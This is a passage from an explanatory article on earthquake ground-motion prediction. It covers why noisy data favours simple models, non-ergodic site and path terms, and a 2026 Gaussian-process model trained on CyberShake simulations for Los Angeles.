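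Agreement among models offers little reassurance. Weatherill and colleagues note that models fitted to overlapping data converge in the middle of the data and don't cover the full range of plausible predictions. Any comparison of a distilled equation with its network should include the earthquake that controls the hazard.

### Why noise helps simple models

Neither an equation nor a network can predict most of the scatter in recorded shaking, which keeps their average errors close. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this kind of noise also favours simple models. Rudin separates problems in which the same inputs can have different outcomes from those in which the inputs determine the outcome. Recognising a chair in a photograph is a problem of the second kind, and complex networks are far better at it than simple models. Ground motion is a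 noisy problem. Nuclear binding energy is determined by its inputs, which may help explain why the formula for it lost so much accuracy.

When Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores and found that a simple scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

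Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, give a four-step explanation:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of data to another.
2. A model that fits its training data well is then more likely to do badly on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test models on data left out of the fit, so they switch to a simpler family of models.
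4. In a simpler family, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model may be among them.

The last step relies on an earlier paper by Semenova, Rudin and Parr. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) showed that, under suitable assumptions, a large set of nearly equally good models implies that a simpler accurate one exists. Semenova and colleagues supported the later argument with experiments. When they added noise to four data sets, testing on held-out data favoured shallower decision trees. Across 19 data sets, the fraction of models nearly as good as the best fell as the model family became more complex.

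For an equation fitted by least squares, the effect of noise has a simple approximate formula. If the equation has *p* coefficients and *n* independent recordings, estimating the coefficients adds about

sigma² × *p*/*n*

to its mean squared error on new data. With a sigma of 0.75 and 1,000 recordings, this is 0.006 for ten coefficients and 0.056 for a hundred. The shorter equation will therefore predict better unless its form costs it more than 0.05, which corresponds to a typical misfit of 0.22, or about 25%. With 10,000 independent recordings, the misfit it can afford shrinks to 0.07. Noise gives short equations less of an advantage as databases grow, though more slowly than the number of recordings suggests, because recordings of one earthquake are not independent.

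The general argument has limits. Most of Semenova and colleagues' proofs concern yes-or-no predictions. Their main result for squared error covers ridge regression with noise added to the inputs, which is more like an error in VS30 than scatter in the shaking. The argument also assumes that the simple family can approximate the complex one. Rudin's simple models include optimised decision trees and sums of freely shaped curves, so the argument supports an additive network more directly than a formula with ten terms. Even where the argument applies, it suggests that a good simple model exists but provides no method for finding it.

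Models with equal average accuracy can also make different predictions, which is a problem for hazard analysis. Semenova and colleagues found that adding noise tended to increase disagreement among nearly equally good models. Two short equations could therefore have the same test score but give very different rates at the example site.

### Scatter that repeats at the same site

What counts as noise also depends on the inputs. If a station stands on a deep basin that amplifies the shaking from every earthquake, an equation without basin depth counts this repeatable effect as scatter.

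The example's higher sigma could come from an equation that typically differs from the best possible prediction by 0.25, as calculated earlier. That difference is fixed at any one site. Suppose the equation predicts 0.25 too little at half of the sites and 0.25 too much at the other half. When it predicts a median of 0.20 g, the true chance of exceeding 1.0 g is 3.5% at the first group of sites and 0.6% at the second. The equation gives 2.1% for both, which is correct on average but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

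Seismologists call this averaging the ergodic assumption. As Kuehn and Scherbaum (2016), in *A Partially Non-Ergodic Ground-Motion Prediction Equation for Europe and the Middle East*, explain, it treats the scatter among many sites as if it were the scatter over time at one site. A non-ergodic model adds terms for effects that repeat:

ln *Y* = ordinary equation + source term + site term + path term + remaining scatter

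The source term depends on the earthquake's location, the site term on the station's location, and the path term on both. *Modeling Non-Ergodic Path Effects Using Conditional Generative Model for Fourier Amplitude Spectra* (Lacour, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with these terms reduce sigma by 30 to 40%. (The abstract has "to" instead of "by", which seems to be a slip.) This reduction is far larger than the 5% difference between the two networks.

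A 30% cut would reduce the example's sigma from 0.749 to 0.524. The variation removed from sigma would become a known difference between sites, so the model would also raise or lower the median. That difference would typically be 0.53, a factor of 1.7.

| Model and site | Median | Sigma | Chance of exceeding 1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic, any site | 0.20 g | 0.749 | 1.6% |
| Non-ergodic, average site | 0.20 g | 0.524 | 0.1% |
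| Non-ergodic, site that shakes harder | 0.34 g | 0.524 | 2.0% |
| Non-ergodic, site that shakes less | 0.12 g | 0.524 | 0.002% |

Non-ergodic models therefore lower the estimated hazard at many sites but raise it at others. Where there are no data to estimate the site and path terms, an analyst has to include their possible range as uncertainty, and the average hazard returns to the ergodic value. For a site in Berkeley, *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021) shows that the ergodic hazard curve is flatter than the non-ergodic ones because the ergodic model has larger scatter.

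### The 2026 Gaussian-process model

One of the largest tests used simulated earthquakes. In *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations*, Zhao, Lavrentiadis and Asimaki (2026) started from ASK14, another of the NGA-West2 equations, and added site and path terms for the Los Angeles area. A Gaussian process estimates these terms as a weighted sum of residuals from the training data, giving the most weight to nearby sites and similar paths. The correlations fade over roughly 9 km.

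Zhao and colleagues trained the model on 4,179 CyberShake earthquakes at 268 sites and tested it on another 4,179, at those sites and at 67 new ones. The errors are for spectral acceleration at a period of two seconds, in natural log units.

| Test | ASK14 | Gaussian process | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New earthquakes, known sites | 0.664 | 0.413 | 37.8% |
| New earthquakes, new sites | 0.657 | 0.448 | 31.8% |

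With only 400 training earthquakes, the reductions were still 36.9% and 30.1%. A perfect model of this kind could have reduced the error by at most about 47%, because the rest comes from differences in how the fault slips. The hazard curves were also closer than ASK14's to those calculated directly from the simulations. The largest gap between the curves was 28% smaller on average across the sites, and the average gap was 59% smaller.

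These figures probably can't be applied directly to recorded PGA. Zhao and colleagues chose a period of two seconds because the high-frequency part of the simulated shaking is partly random and lacks site-specific effects. They also compared the new model with the published ASK14, which they had not refitted to the simulations, so part of the gain may come from correcting an overall offset.

Errors in the median and sigma can act in opposite directions, as Zhao and colleagues showed when they modelled the power outages from a magnitude 6.7 earthquake on the Puente Hills fault, close to central Los Angeles. ASK14 greatly underestimated the number of people without power because it predicted too little shaking in the deep basin near the city centre. When they corrected its median but kept its larger sigma, it greatly overestimated the number. They report that excess scatter of this kind can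 cause the risk to be overestimated by up to a factor of two.

### How much of this an equation can hold

An equation can include some of these effects if its coefficients vary by region. Kuehn and Scherbaum fitted one equation to 1,261 recordings from nine regions of Europe and the Middle East. They assumed that each region's coefficients came from a shared bell curve, so the estimates for Sicily, which had only seven recordings, also drew on data from the other regions. Letting the coefficients vary reduced the scatter, mainly the part that differs between stations. Varying only the constant helped little, so the regions also differed in how shaking changes with magnitude, distance or site conditions.

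Terms for individual sites and paths need much more information. Lacour and colleagues used a neural network with 678,000 parameters to generate path effects for the San Francisco Bay Area from the coordinates of earthquakes and stations. They trained it on 5,108 recordings of 737 earthquakes of magnitude 2 to 4. The network predicts Fourier amplitudes. Corrections to these, unlike corrections to spectral acceleration, can be learned from small earthquakes and applied to large ones. The predictions were consistent with those of a Gaussian-process model for the same area. The remaining scatter was 0.40, but this is not independent evidence of accuracy because they tuned the network to match that value, which came from earlier studies.

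A short equation distilled from such a network would have to average over the coordinates and so lose the information that reduces sigma. The Gaussian-process model and the 2020 European hazard model avoid this by adding local or regional corrections to an ordinary backbone equation. The equation describes how shaking generally changes with magnitude and distance, and the corrections can be as detailed as the local data allow.
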